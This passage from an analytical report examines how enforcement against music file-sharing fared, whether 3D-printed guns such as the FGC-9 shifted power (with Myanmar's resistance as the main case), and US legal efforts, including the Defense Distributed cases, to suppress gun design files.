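A collapse in new music would show up on at least one of these measures, though nobody can observe the music that would have come out without Napster, and it might have been better still. The companies lost a great deal of revenue, but the supply of songs doesn't appear to have become worse for listeners. Many of the downloads went to people who would never have bought the album. In a survey of college students that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf cite, the students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and the ones they had downloaded at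 $10.66, which was less than a typical CD cost.

### Suing users and closing sites

The record industry sued thousands of individual Americans. According to the review by Danaher and colleagues, the publicity made people less inclined to share infringing files, but most of the files stayed available. This is roughly what one would expect, since copying can restart from a single remaining copy.

Laws aimed at users did raise sales in some places. France's "three strikes" law of 2009, known as HADOPI, warned internet subscribers and then penalized those who carried on. Digital music sales rose by about 25%, but digital formats were still only 37% of European consumers' spending on recorded music in 2013, so the gain across all formats was much smaller. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take file-sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to their earlier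 level after enforcement slackened. A study of similar warning schemes in six countries found no gain at the cinema box office.

These measures seem to work as long as people expect enforcement. They are also expensive and unpopular, and Danaher and colleagues say governments have become reluctant to use them.

So copyright owners went after the suppliers again. In 2012 the US authorities shut down Megaupload, a site where users stored more than 25 petabytes of files, most of them pirated. Digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by between 6.5% and 8.5% afterwards. When German authorities shut Kino.to, which held only links to films on other sites, legal viewing did not rise, and new link sites replaced it. The results probably differed because rebuilding a storage site means finding and uploading all the files again, whereas a list of links is easy to copy.

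### One blocked site or fifty-three

A court can also order internet providers to block access to a site without shutting the site down. Danaher and colleagues compared three rounds of blocking in the UK. The six largest providers, with 98% of the market, had to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected comparison group. The researchers instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them, before and after the blocks. If a block pushes people towards legal services, heavy users should increase their use of those services the most. The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing; the 2014 panel had 24,620 people. The table gives average monthly visits by the heaviest users of the blocked sites in each round.

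| Type of site | 2012: one site blocked | 2013: 19 blocked | 2014: 53 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | 231 → 12 | 52 → 5 | 85 → 16 |
| Other piracy sites | 96 → 115 | 15 → 9 | 179 → 62 |
| Paid streaming sites | 2.7 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 6.8 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

After The Pirate Bay block, the heaviest users went to other piracy sites more often and to paid ones slightly less. The extra visits replaced only about a tenth of the lost ones, although copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses may explain some of the gap. After the larger rounds, visits to the remaining piracy sites fell as well, and use of paid streaming among those affected rose by between 7% and 12% once the researchers had allowed for the general growth in streaming. (The 2014 column describes only 122 people, so its exact numbers mean little.)

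Their explanation is that switching takes effort. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses most of the sites they know has to find a new one, learn to use it and risk picking up a virus. A monthly subscription then starts to look reasonable.

Another difference between the rounds is that people had few legal sites to switch to in 2012. This may partly explain why that year's block failed to move them to legal sites. Netflix had launched in the UK only in January 2012, four months before the first block, and few people used any paid service then.

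The gains may also have faded later. The study followed people for only three months after each round (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2020). TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* put the cost of an unopposed blocking order at about £14,000 per site, plus £3,600 a year to maintain it. At those prices, the 2014 round alone would have cost roughly £740,000 upfront and £190,000 a year to maintain. The same article reported that The Pirate Bay opened normally on one of the providers that was supposed to be blocking it.

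Site blocking is the closest thing in this record to a test of a rule that restricts one complement while the files stay online. When one site was blocked, people found substitutes, as Cody Wilson would have predicted. When dozens were blocked at once, copying fell for at least three months, as the complements view predicts.

### Cox v. Sony

American record companies tried to make internet providers enforce copyright by suing them for damages. Nobody can share files online without a provider, and there are few enough providers to make them a chokepoint. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, which has millions of subscribers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their monthly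 fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court upheld part of the verdict and ordered a new calculation of the damages.

The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the Court should have left room for other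 kinds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The decision undoes some of what the record companies won in 2001. Napster lost because it knew about particular files and failed to act, and the music companies proved the same kind of knowledge and inaction against Cox. Napster might well lose again today because its service existed for copying music. But a general-purpose company that merely knows what some of its customers are doing now faces much less legal risk in the United States. British-style blocking is a separate question, because a British court can order a provider to block a site without finding that the provider did anything wrong.

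### Who was better off in the end

The music business recovered even though file-sharing never went away. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf calculated from network data that the volume of file-sharing grew by more than 40% between 2008 and 2014. Worldwide revenue from recorded music rose 6.4% to $31.7 billion in 2025, its eleventh consecutive year of growth, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). Streaming brought in 69.6% of it, according to the industry body IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). In the United States in 2011, streaming and subscriptions together made up only about 5% of consumer spending on recorded music.

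Enforcement can explain only a small part of that change. The best result from blocking sites is a 7% to 12% rise in the use of paid sites, while streaming grew many times over, including in countries that blocked little. A cheap legal service with nearly everything on it probably kept more people away from piracy than the lawsuits did.

Listeners gained the most in ability, and at a low price. Paid subscriptions produced 52.4% of the 2025 total and had 837 million users, or about $20 a year per user at wholesale, after the streaming companies took their cut. A college student in 2003 would have paid roughly that for one or two albums. In exchange, listeners gave up some of the control that file-sharing had given them. Subscribers lose access to their music when they stop paying, even though they could have played a downloaded song for as long as they kept the file.

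The record companies lost much of their income for fifteen years and have been recovering it since, though they may not have recovered all of it. By 2013 revenue outside the United States was 62% below its 1999 level after inflation. To catch up, it would have had to grow to 2.6 times its 2013 level, but eleven years of growth at the 2025 rate would only double it, before inflation. The companies also lost some control over prices. When Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, it insisted on selling songs individually, and news reports that Liebowitz cites suggest that it forced the labels to accept lower prices than they wanted. Before Napster no retailer had much power to do that, but piracy weakened the labels' bargaining position, and Apple, with its popular music player and online shop, took advantage.

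But Apple still needed the labels' permission, and so does every streaming service. Copyright is much easier to enforce against a company with an office, investors and a bank account than against millions of teenagers. This fits the complements view quite well, since the scarce complements were the legal right to a large catalog and a service that people were willing to pay for. It is harder to measure how the rights holders and the services divide the money. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026) notes that the $31.7 billion counts only what reaches labels, distributors and artists, which leaves out whatever the platforms keep.

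Artists get their share mostly through the labels, which paid them 34.8% of revenue in 2023, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. The figure comes from IFPI, which represents the labels. A growing share would be evidence that power had shifted towards musicians, but one year's figure can't show whether the share grew.

The studies also disagree about which artists bore the losses. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found no losses, and no difference between stars and unknowns. In the student survey, downloading had no effect on purchases of the biggest hits, but across all the music the students had acquired, every five downloaded albums replaced one sale, which could mean that smaller artists suffered more. Liebowitz mentions one study that found file-sharing helped lesser-known acts at the expense of stars, and a later, larger one that found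 the reverse.

Some evidence from film suggests that piracy can help lesser-known work. After Megaupload closed, box-office revenue rose for big films and fell for small independent ones, perhaps because small films depend on word of mouth, including from people who had watched pirated copies.

The same percentage loss would have hurt stars and newcomers differently. In Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's sample, albums on the main Billboard chart sold about 744,000 copies on average in 17 weeks, while albums on the chart for new artists sold about 16,000. A 20% loss would have meant about 149,000 fewer sales for the star and 3,200 fewer for the newcomer. Stars and their labels would have lost most of the money, but newcomers were the ones who might have had to give up music for another job.

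## Did home-made guns shift power to the people who could make them?

Unlike a downloaded song, a gun design downloaded in 2013 was of little use without a 3D printer, which few people owned, and the printed gun barely worked. The printers and designs have improved a great deal since then, so many more people can now make a gun at home. It is much less clear that this has given them any power over the governments they distrust. Myanmar is the hardest test because, after the army seized power in 2021, its opponents had a strong enemy, very few guns and free access to the designs.

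### From the Liberator to the FGC-9

Cody Wilson's Liberator, a 3D-printed gun, fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. *Printing Violence* (2025), a white paper from the US gun-control group Everytown, describes it as more of a theoretical threat than a practical one. Veillon (2026) argues in *From Filament to Firepower* that it mattered because it showed that a gun could be sent anywhere as data and printed there.

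In 2014 Wilson's company began selling the Ghost Gunner, a desktop mill that turns a nearly finished metal receiver into a finished one. The owner then adds factory-made parts, which people in the United States can buy without a background check.

A general-purpose printer can make a plastic frame that does the same job. In *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (2024), Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues collected 186 cases involving printed guns and gun parts from police and press reports. They note that a gun with a printed frame can perform as well as a conventional one, which is to be expected when most of its parts are factory-made.

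None of this helps much in countries that regulate the other parts too. In 2020, a German designer calling himself JStark1809 released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun meant for those countries. Most of it is 3D-printed, and the rest is made from ordinary hardware that no country regulates as gun parts. Primitivi (2024), in *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, puts the cost at under $500, not counting the printer, and the work at about two weeks.

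| | What it let a person do | What it still required |
|---|---|---|
| Liberator (2013) | Fire a few single shots | A printer, which few people had |
| Ghost Gunner (2014) | Own a metal gun with no serial number | A special mill, an unfinished receiver and factory parts |
| Printed frame | Do the same with an ordinary printer | Factory parts, which many countries regulate |
| FGC-9 (2020) | Own a semi-automatic gun without buying a regulated part | A printer, some skill and weeks of work |

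All four also need ammunition, which turns out to matter a great deal.

Accounts differ on how good the newer guns are. Veillon, a former US marine, says the best designs last for thousands of rounds. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* (2025) reports that a well-made FGC-9 can compare with a factory gun, but that most have defects and the quality depends heavily on who made it. Both could be right, since Veillon is describing what a design can do and the article covers what people tend to produce from it.

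Meanwhile 3D printers became common, growing from an estimated 30,000 worldwide in 2012 to over 3 million in 2026, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story. High-end machines still cost thousands of dollars, but CBS News' *Radical gun rights movement "3D2A" and 3D printers spark rapid rise* gives a starting price of $200. Gun makers don't need a special printer. Of the 106 printers Schaufelbühl and colleagues identified in their cases, about half belonged to a single line of cheap hobby machines.

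Recorded cases stayed at a handful a year until 2020, then rose sharply from 2021. Printers had been spreading throughout that time, so the better designs that appeared around 2020 probably explain more of the rise than the printers do. Police had also started to publicize such cases more often, so part of the rise may be due to publicity.

### The people who design them

No company makes the FGC-9. Wilson ran a company under his own name at a known address, and the US government pursued both him and the company. Most of the designers who followed him work under false names, and many are outside the United States. They publish a design, other people build it and report what broke, and someone fixes the file. Veillon compares this to open-source software development. By April 2023, researchers had found more than 1,000 designs at about 2,100 places online, according to Everytown.

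Supporters call the movement 3D2A, for 3D printing and the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. CBS News reports that it includes anarchists and people from the far left and far right, who agree on little except that anyone should be free to make a gun.

These volunteers have made one complement, a gunsmith's skill, much easier to get. A beginner with a jammed gun can describe the problem to a stranger who has seen it before. Fighters in Myanmar did this, according to The Diplomat.

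### Myanmar after the coup

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, and within months civilians formed local militias to fight the army. Most became known as People's Defence Forces, and many support a shadow government of ousted politicians. Myanmar also has older and much stronger ethnic armies near its borders, some of which run their own arms factories.

The new militias had almost nothing to fight with. According to Frontier Myanmar's *'Hard to fight'*, many in central Myanmar started with flintlock rifles and home-made bombs. In June 2021 Agence France-Presse visited villagers making rifles by hand in the jungle, and reported in The Jordan Times' *With homemade rifles, Myanmar self-defence groups take fight to junta* that the guns didn't always hit their targets.

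Some groups then set up 3D-printing workshops in apartment blocks and in the jungle, and the FGC-9 became the first printed gun used in an active war zone. The Diplomat counted at least 21 reported incidents involving printed guns between 2021 and July 2024. The army seized 60 FGC-9s in September 2023 and another 30 in May 2024.

Nobody has published the total number of printed guns made. If the army found one in twenty, which is only a guess, there were about 1,800. Nearly 1,000 resistance fighters took part in a single attack on an army base in April 2025, so even on that generous guess, printed guns could have armed only a small part of the resistance.

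The fighters mostly kept home-made guns out of pitched battles. They used them to guard checkpoints and to train recruits, which left the scarce factory guns for the front line. They also ambushed police stations and army posts with them and took the weapons there. Primitivi describes these raids as a feedback loop, in which fighters use a poor gun to capture a better one, then use the better one to capture more.

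This is the best version of the equalizing claim, because a printed gun doesn't need to match the army's rifles if it is good enough to capture one. The plastic Liberator was named after a crude pistol that the United States made in 1942 so that resistance fighters in occupied countries could capture better guns. A group with no guns may have gained a lot from its first few. But Primitivi also says that only a few combat operations involved printed guns, so the loop can't have supplied much of the resistance's arsenal.

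Most of the arsenal came from the ethnic armies. From late 2021, militia members went to the borders for training and came home with military rifles, some from factories in Kachin State and others from Wa State factories that copy a Chinese model. In October 2023, three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027, an offensive that took a large part of northern Shan State. That opened new supply routes, and captured army rifles came up for sale. One fighter told Frontier Myanmar that it had become a "buyer's market".

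### When the rifles ran short

In 2025 the supply of guns from the ethnic armies to the militias largely stopped, while the files and printers for making guns were still available, so the year is a useful test of what home-made guns could do. China had been pressing the ethnic armies to make peace with the government and stop arming the militias. In August the most powerful of them, the United Wa State Army, announced that it would no longer support other groups' military activities. The price of an automatic rifle rose from about 10 million kyat (roughly $2,500) to about 25 million.

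At under $500, an FGC-9 would have cost about a fifth of the old price of a rifle and a twelfth of the new one. If fighters had seen the two as even rough substitutes, they should have gone back to printing guns when rifle prices rose. But the fighters Frontier Myanmar interviewed or quoted talked about high-interest loans, pawned handguns and appeals for donations. They mentioned hand-made rocket-propelled grenades, but not printed guns. This is only one article, and some groups may have been printing guns quietly, but it suggests that people who had used both would rather go into debt for a factory rifle than print a gun.

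Printing also couldn't solve their worst problem, a shortage of ammunition. The attack in April 2025 failed when the fighters ran out, although they outnumbered the defenders. One militia told reporters that a major battle takes at least 30,000 bullets. At the new price of 8,500 kyat each, that comes to 255 million kyat, the price of ten rifles. The militia's own figure for the cost was about a tenth of that, which doesn't fit the price per bullet.

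Veillon thinks ammunition will become less of an obstacle because hobbyists are working on that too. He concedes that home production is still hazardous and far from industrial scale, and that printed guns don't displace conventional arms trafficking at scale. His main argument is that as armed groups learn to make their own weapons, sanctions and seizures will no longer reliably hold them back. Events in 2025 count against that, at least for now. One supplier changed its policy under pressure from one government, and militias hundreds of miles away had to call off attacks. In the terms of the complements view, the chokepoint was the supply of rifles and bullets, and the files didn't help the militias get around it.

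### Drones did more

Cheap drones gave the resistance a much bigger advantage than printed guns did. Fighters bought commercial models or built their own, often with some printed parts, and dropped more than 25,000 bombs on army bases during Operation 1027, according to The Diplomat. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, an analyst at the conflict-monitoring group ACLED said that skill with drones also won the militias the respect and cooperation of the bigger ethnic armies. 3D printers may have helped the resistance more by making drone parts than by making guns.

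The advantage didn't last. ACLED reports that the army learned from its opponents, built a drone program with help from its allies, jammed the resistance's drones and disrupted the trade in parts. The Diplomat reports that from late 2023 the army was getting advanced drones from China, Russia and Belarus. The army had to buy the means to respond, and it could afford them. This fits almost exactly Orwell's condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it.

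The war is still going on, and in November 2026 state media said that the army had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). But Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reports less success for the army in Rakhine State in the west. The balance has shifted back and forth with alliances, drones, ammunition and Chinese policy. Printed guns probably helped some militias survive their first year or two, but it is hard to find a point at which they changed the course of the war.

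### Where guns are hard to buy

A printed gun should make the most difference where other guns are hard to get. At first sight, the figures fit this expectation. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 0.10 cases per 100,000 people in Canada and 0.06 in Australia, compared with 0.02 in the United States.

These rates come largely from press reports, though, and a printed gun is bigger news in Australia than in the United States. The researchers found 70 American cases in about nine years. US police recovered more than 300 printed guns in 2024 alone, according to Everytown figures cited by CBS News. A case can include several guns and the periods differ, but the American rate is clearly far too low. The true rate in the United States could easily be higher than in Canada.

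The kinds of gun that police find are better evidence, because uneven newspaper coverage shouldn't much affect which designs people choose. Most of the printed frames in the collection turned up in the United States, where federal law controls only that part. In Europe and Oceania, most printed guns were hybrids like the FGC-9, which avoid regulated parts. German and Swiss law also controls barrels and other components, and British law bans making any component without permission. People print whatever their own law makes hard to buy, which is a good sign that the files let them get around it.

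Some people in Europe will pay someone else to make the gun and risk prison for it. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four online offers of FGC-9s for between €900 and €2,500, which is several times the cost of the materials but less than the price of a factory-made submachine gun on the dark web. So for most people in strict countries, having the file is not enough to get the gun.

Strict laws alone don't predict where people print guns, either. When SEESAC, which works on arms control in south-eastern Europe, released a study of printed guns, police in the Western Balkans had not reported seizing any. The wars of the 1990s left many military weapons in the region, so criminals there have little reason to spend two weeks printing a gun. Police may have missed some, but the lack of reported seizures is what one would expect if people print guns only when they can't get better ones.

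Even in countries with strict gun laws, printing competes with other illegal sources of guns. In Europe, one of the main ones is blank-firing pistols converted to fire real bullets. In June 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) still placed printed weapons "on the periphery of the illicit arms spectrum" in *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons*, although it also said that production had increased significantly since 2020.

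### Do they deter governments or protect anyone?

Wilson told an interviewer in 2012 that guns were useful "to bloodily overthrow your government". JStark1809, whose real name was Jacob Duygu, called his gun the FGC, which Everytown notes stands for "Fuck Gun Control". Few people expect a revolution in a rich democracy, so the more plausible claim is about deterrence, that a government will treat its citizens more carefully if it knows they can arm themselves.

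Deterrence is difficult to test because a government that holds back leaves no record of it. Hardly anyone in Myanmar had printed a gun when the generals took power, so the coup doesn't settle whether printed guns deter governments. The war since then shows that an army can keep fighting for years after its opponents start making them.

The claim that home-made guns shift power to their makers is hard to support in the United States, where it is most popular, because American civilians already own hundreds of millions of factory guns. Whether or not those guns deter the government, a few thousand printed ones won't change that. The argument could apply only in countries where civilians have few guns. Several countries with stricter gun laws than the United States, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, have responded to printed guns by making the files illegal, according to UNIDIR. That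 suggests their governments take printed guns seriously, though more as a problem for the police than as a limit on government power.

The claim that home-made guns protect people who are refused ordinary ones is more persuasive, and Myanmar is the best evidence for it. The only authority that could have licensed the militias' guns was the army they were fighting, but they could download the files without anyone's approval. This is awkward for people who support both gun control and the resistance, as the trade site 3DPrint.com noted in *Myanmar Rebels Rely on 3D Printed Guns to Fight Military Junta*. Keeping gun files off the internet everywhere would have kept them from the militias too.

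But nobody has to approve the download anywhere else either. In the United States, federal law bars people convicted of serious crimes or domestic violence, among others, from having guns, and background checks have blocked more than 5 million sales. Many of these people may have a real need for protection, but they are often a danger to others. New York police told CBS News that they find more than 20% of printed ghost guns in the hands or homes of people under 18. UNIDIR links printed weapons primarily to organized crime, the drug trade and traffickers, and counts at least 52 incidents involving extremists between January 2017 and August 2025. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (Dass, 2024) finds that among extremists, printed guns are more common on the far right than among jihadists.

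Police find guns while investigating crimes, so these figures will leave out most peaceful owners. Anyone who scared off an attacker with an illegal gun would have good reason not to report it. The figures must therefore undercount defensive uses, but we can't tell from this whether there are many of them.

In public, Duygu spoke against racism and presented his gun as a defense for everyone. A researcher at King's College London later traced anonymous posts to him. In those posts, which Everytown quotes, he said that a man who had murdered six people in California "was right". Duygu died in 2021, soon after a police raid. His views don't make the gun less useful to a militia in Myanmar, but they are a reason not to assume that people who publish weapons for the oppressed have thought much about who else will use them.

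The protection argument is therefore convincing when the authority refusing the gun is itself the danger, but much weaker when the authority refuses because the applicant has already harmed other people. A published file helps both kinds of applicant equally.

### Most guns still come from factories

If home production had shifted power away from gun companies, their share of the guns in circulation should have fallen. The best available figures cover guns that police recover in crimes, and people who commit crimes have the strongest reason to want a gun with no serial number. In data from 49 US cities, Everytown (2025) found that four manufacturers, Glock, Taurus, Smith & Wesson and Ruger, made 55% of the guns recovered in 2024, although thousands of other companies have licenses to make guns.

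Everytown campaigns against these companies, and the cities chose to take part, so the exact percentage may not hold for the whole country, but the size of the gap is hard to dispute. The full data set has about 350,000 guns, mostly from a five-year period, or roughly 70,000 a year. The 300 or so printed guns that police reported in 2024 would be less than 0.5% of that, and still under 5% even if police had missed nine out of ten.

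Within a few years, file-sharing cut record companies' sales and weakened their bargaining position with Apple. Gun companies seem to have suffered nothing similar. Glock's share of recovered guns rose from 18% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, while printed guns were becoming reliable. Many of the most popular printed frames are modelled on Glock's pistols, and an American who prints one still has to buy the rest of the gun.

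## Can a published gun design be withdrawn?

Governments have been trying to control gun design files since the first printable pistol appeared, though home-made guns are still a small share of the guns that American police recover. A government may want to erase a file, make it harder to find, or be able to charge people caught with it. Critics usually point out that the files are still online, which is a good objection to a law meant to erase them but a weaker one to laws with the other aims.

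### The Liberator, 2013 to 2018

Cody Wilson fired the Liberator at a private range in Austin, Texas, on May 6, 2013, and put the plans online the next day, according to *The Liberator*, a page from the V&A design museum in London. People downloaded them 100,000 times in two days.

On May 8 the State Department wrote to Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, telling it to remove the files until the department had ruled on whether they needed an export license. US law requires a license to export weapons or the technical data for making them, and the department considered posting a file where foreigners could download it to be an export. Wilson complied, but Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* quotes him as saying that removing them from public access might be "an impossible standard".

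Even if 99.9% of the first 100,000 downloaders had deleted the file, 100 copies would have been left, and any one of their owners could have uploaded it again. Smithsonian Magazine's *3D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* noted at the time that taking the plans off one site is very different from taking them off the web. The plans were soon on The Pirate Bay.

The department took about two years to answer. It decided that six of the original files needed a license, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. It didn't restrict exports of the Ghost Gunner, the company's desktop mill, or of its manual. It controlled only the files that told the mill how to cut a rifle receiver. This was odd, because anyone could copy the files for free, while someone had to build and ship the mill.

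In May 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department, arguing that requiring publishers to get approval in advance violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them publish while the case went on. The trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld his decision by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

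The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would deprive the publishers of their rights for only a few years, but if the court wrongly allowed publication, the new files "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign sites, even if the government eventually won. The court's main reason for keeping the new files offline was that the old ones had not been successfully withdrawn. The judges cited the Liberator files, which were still on The Pirate Bay three years later.

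Judge Jones wrote in dissent that the files were lawful and unclassified, and that in nearly forty years of arms export controls the department had never before acted against someone for posting files online. She also thought the danger was small because the world was already "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the world was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns anywhere with almost no skill. That distinction was reasonable in 2016, though the better designs that would test it came later.

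The majority did not rule on whether gun files are speech, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. The government then settled, and in July 2018 it gave Defense Distributed a license to publish and almost $40,000. A State Department spokeswoman said the Justice Department had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds. More than 20 state attorneys general challenged the settlement, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release, a few days after the files had returned to the company's site.

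In 2020 the federal government moved export control of ordinary guns to the Commerce Department, whose rules still covered posting gun files online if they were ready to feed into a machine.

### New Jersey goes after the publisher

That July, without waiting for the federal case, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents and threatened to sue under the state's negligence and public nuisance laws. The company took the files down and started selling them by mail on USB drives and memory cards, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

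The state legislature closed that route in November 2018, and the mail-order business ended that month. The new law made it a crime to distribute "by any means" digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, if the recipient was in New Jersey and had no license to make guns. It also banned unlicensed people from printing guns. Both are second-degree crimes, which normally carry five to ten years in prison.

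When Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, it screened the people who asked for them. It now turns away anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms license. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the company's case, Blackman and Flores (2026) say the company excludes those New Jersey residents because of the law.

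New Jersey therefore changed the behavior of a company 1,500 miles away that had built its reputation on defying gun laws. Like Napster, Defense Distributed is a company that officials can find. State officials named its owner, and Blackman and Flores quote the attorney general's warning at the signing ceremony that "we will come after you". The attorney general had also urged the company's internet providers to drop it.

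The same pressure has much less effect on someone like the designer of the FGC-9, who released it from Germany under a false name during the litigation.

### Is a gun file speech?

The New Jersey case took more than seven years to reach a ruling on the speech question, partly because federal courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed about which should hear it. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the lawsuit's dismissal.

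Judge Krause's opinion distinguishes speech that the First Amendment *covers* from speech that it *protects*, which people often confuse. Speech is covered if a court has to ask whether the government may restrict it, and protected if the government then fails to justify the restriction. For example, the government can punish a threat of violence even though the threat is made of words.

Most earlier decisions had treated code as speech covered by the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), export rules prevented a professor from posting encryption code to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, based in Ohio, compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that humans write and read. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program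 that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, in New York, accepted that the code was speech but still upheld the law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

The Third Circuit agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but refused to assume that it always does. It said the amendment does not protect code that only makes a machine do something and that nobody uses or intends to use to express an idea. The court rejected the comparison to a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas running a program may express nothing. It preferred law professor Orin Kerr's comparison to kicking someone in the shins, which communicates the idea of such a kick very well but which nobody has a right to do.

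To tell the difference, a court has to look at the particular code. It should ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, what it is for, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code communicates. The publishers didn't give enough detail in their complaint to answer these questions. They listed file formats and said that the files expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but didn't explain how. They didn't even make clear which files the New Jersey law covered. A text file about federal gun law, for example, is plainly legal to send to anyone.

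The trial judge had invited the publishers to add the missing details. They declined and appealed instead, so the dismissal became final.

### What the court left open

The ruling is narrower than either side's publicity suggests. The judges said that they couldn't tell whether these files were expressive. The headline of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) implies that the court weighed the New Jersey law against the First Amendment and upheld it. Everytown Law is the legal arm of the gun-control group Everytown, whose support fund had filed a brief in the case. From the other side, Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the court held pure code to be unprotected because it isn't expressive.

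They did not decide:

- whether design files for guns are speech
- whether New Jersey could justify the law if they are
- whether the law restricts too much speech, or stops it in advance
- whether the Second Amendment includes a right to make a gun at home

On the last point, the court found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because nobody had claimed that the law had stopped them from printing a gun. It rejected outright the publishers' argument that the law was too vague because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. It said the test is whether a file can program a printer to make a gun, which a jury can decide.

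Wilson called the ruling a "purposeful evasion of the question", according to Courthouse News. His side has a point about the delay, since thirteen years after the first takedown no appeals court had decided whether a gun file is speech. But the publishers could easily have described their files in more detail, and a fuller complaint might have led to a ruling on that question.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

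The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the panel had relied on technicalities. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and in August the publishers asked the Supreme Court to hear it (No. 26-184).

The petition raises two disagreements between appeals courts, one of them about where the case belongs. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that a Texas judge was wrong to send it to New Jersey, and told him to ask for it back. The New Jersey court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal.

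The other is about code, where Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considers function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech, then considers its function when deciding how far the government can regulate it. Under the new ruling, a publisher has to show that its code is expressive before the government has to justify regulating it. They compare code with threats and incitement, which courts treat as speech even though the government can often punish them. A federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within two weeks and denied another plaintiff temporary relief because its complaint lacked the necessary facts.

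The Third Circuit discussed *Junger* by name and rejected its reasoning, so the two circuits do disagree. It is less certain that gun files would do better in the Sixth Circuit, because *Junger* was about code that people write and read, while a design file mostly describes a shape. The Third Circuit noted that such files may not fit the usual categories of code. The publishers say this helps them, because their files "do not self-execute" and are closer to a blueprint than to a program. Whether that is true of each file is a factual question, and the courts have almost no facts about the files, which could make the Supreme Court reluctant to take this case.

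New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. According to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court asked for a response on September 24 and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. In early December the Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case. As Edwards notes, a single justice can request a response, so the request is weak evidence about the outcome.

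New Jersey's law might survive even if the publishers convince a court that their gun designs are speech. The Second Circuit treated the DVD program as speech, and the government still won. New Jersey might win the same way if it could show that its law targets making guns, not ideas about them.

### Laws against holding or sharing the files

New Jersey punishes people who pass a gun file on, but not people who merely have one. New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed on May 27, 2026 as part of the state budget, does some of both. It passed the Assembly by 93 votes to 47 and the Senate by 39 to 22, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026* (2026) gives August 25 as the date on which the new crimes took effect. (The same budget requires 3D printers to block gun parts, which is a rule on machines, not files.)

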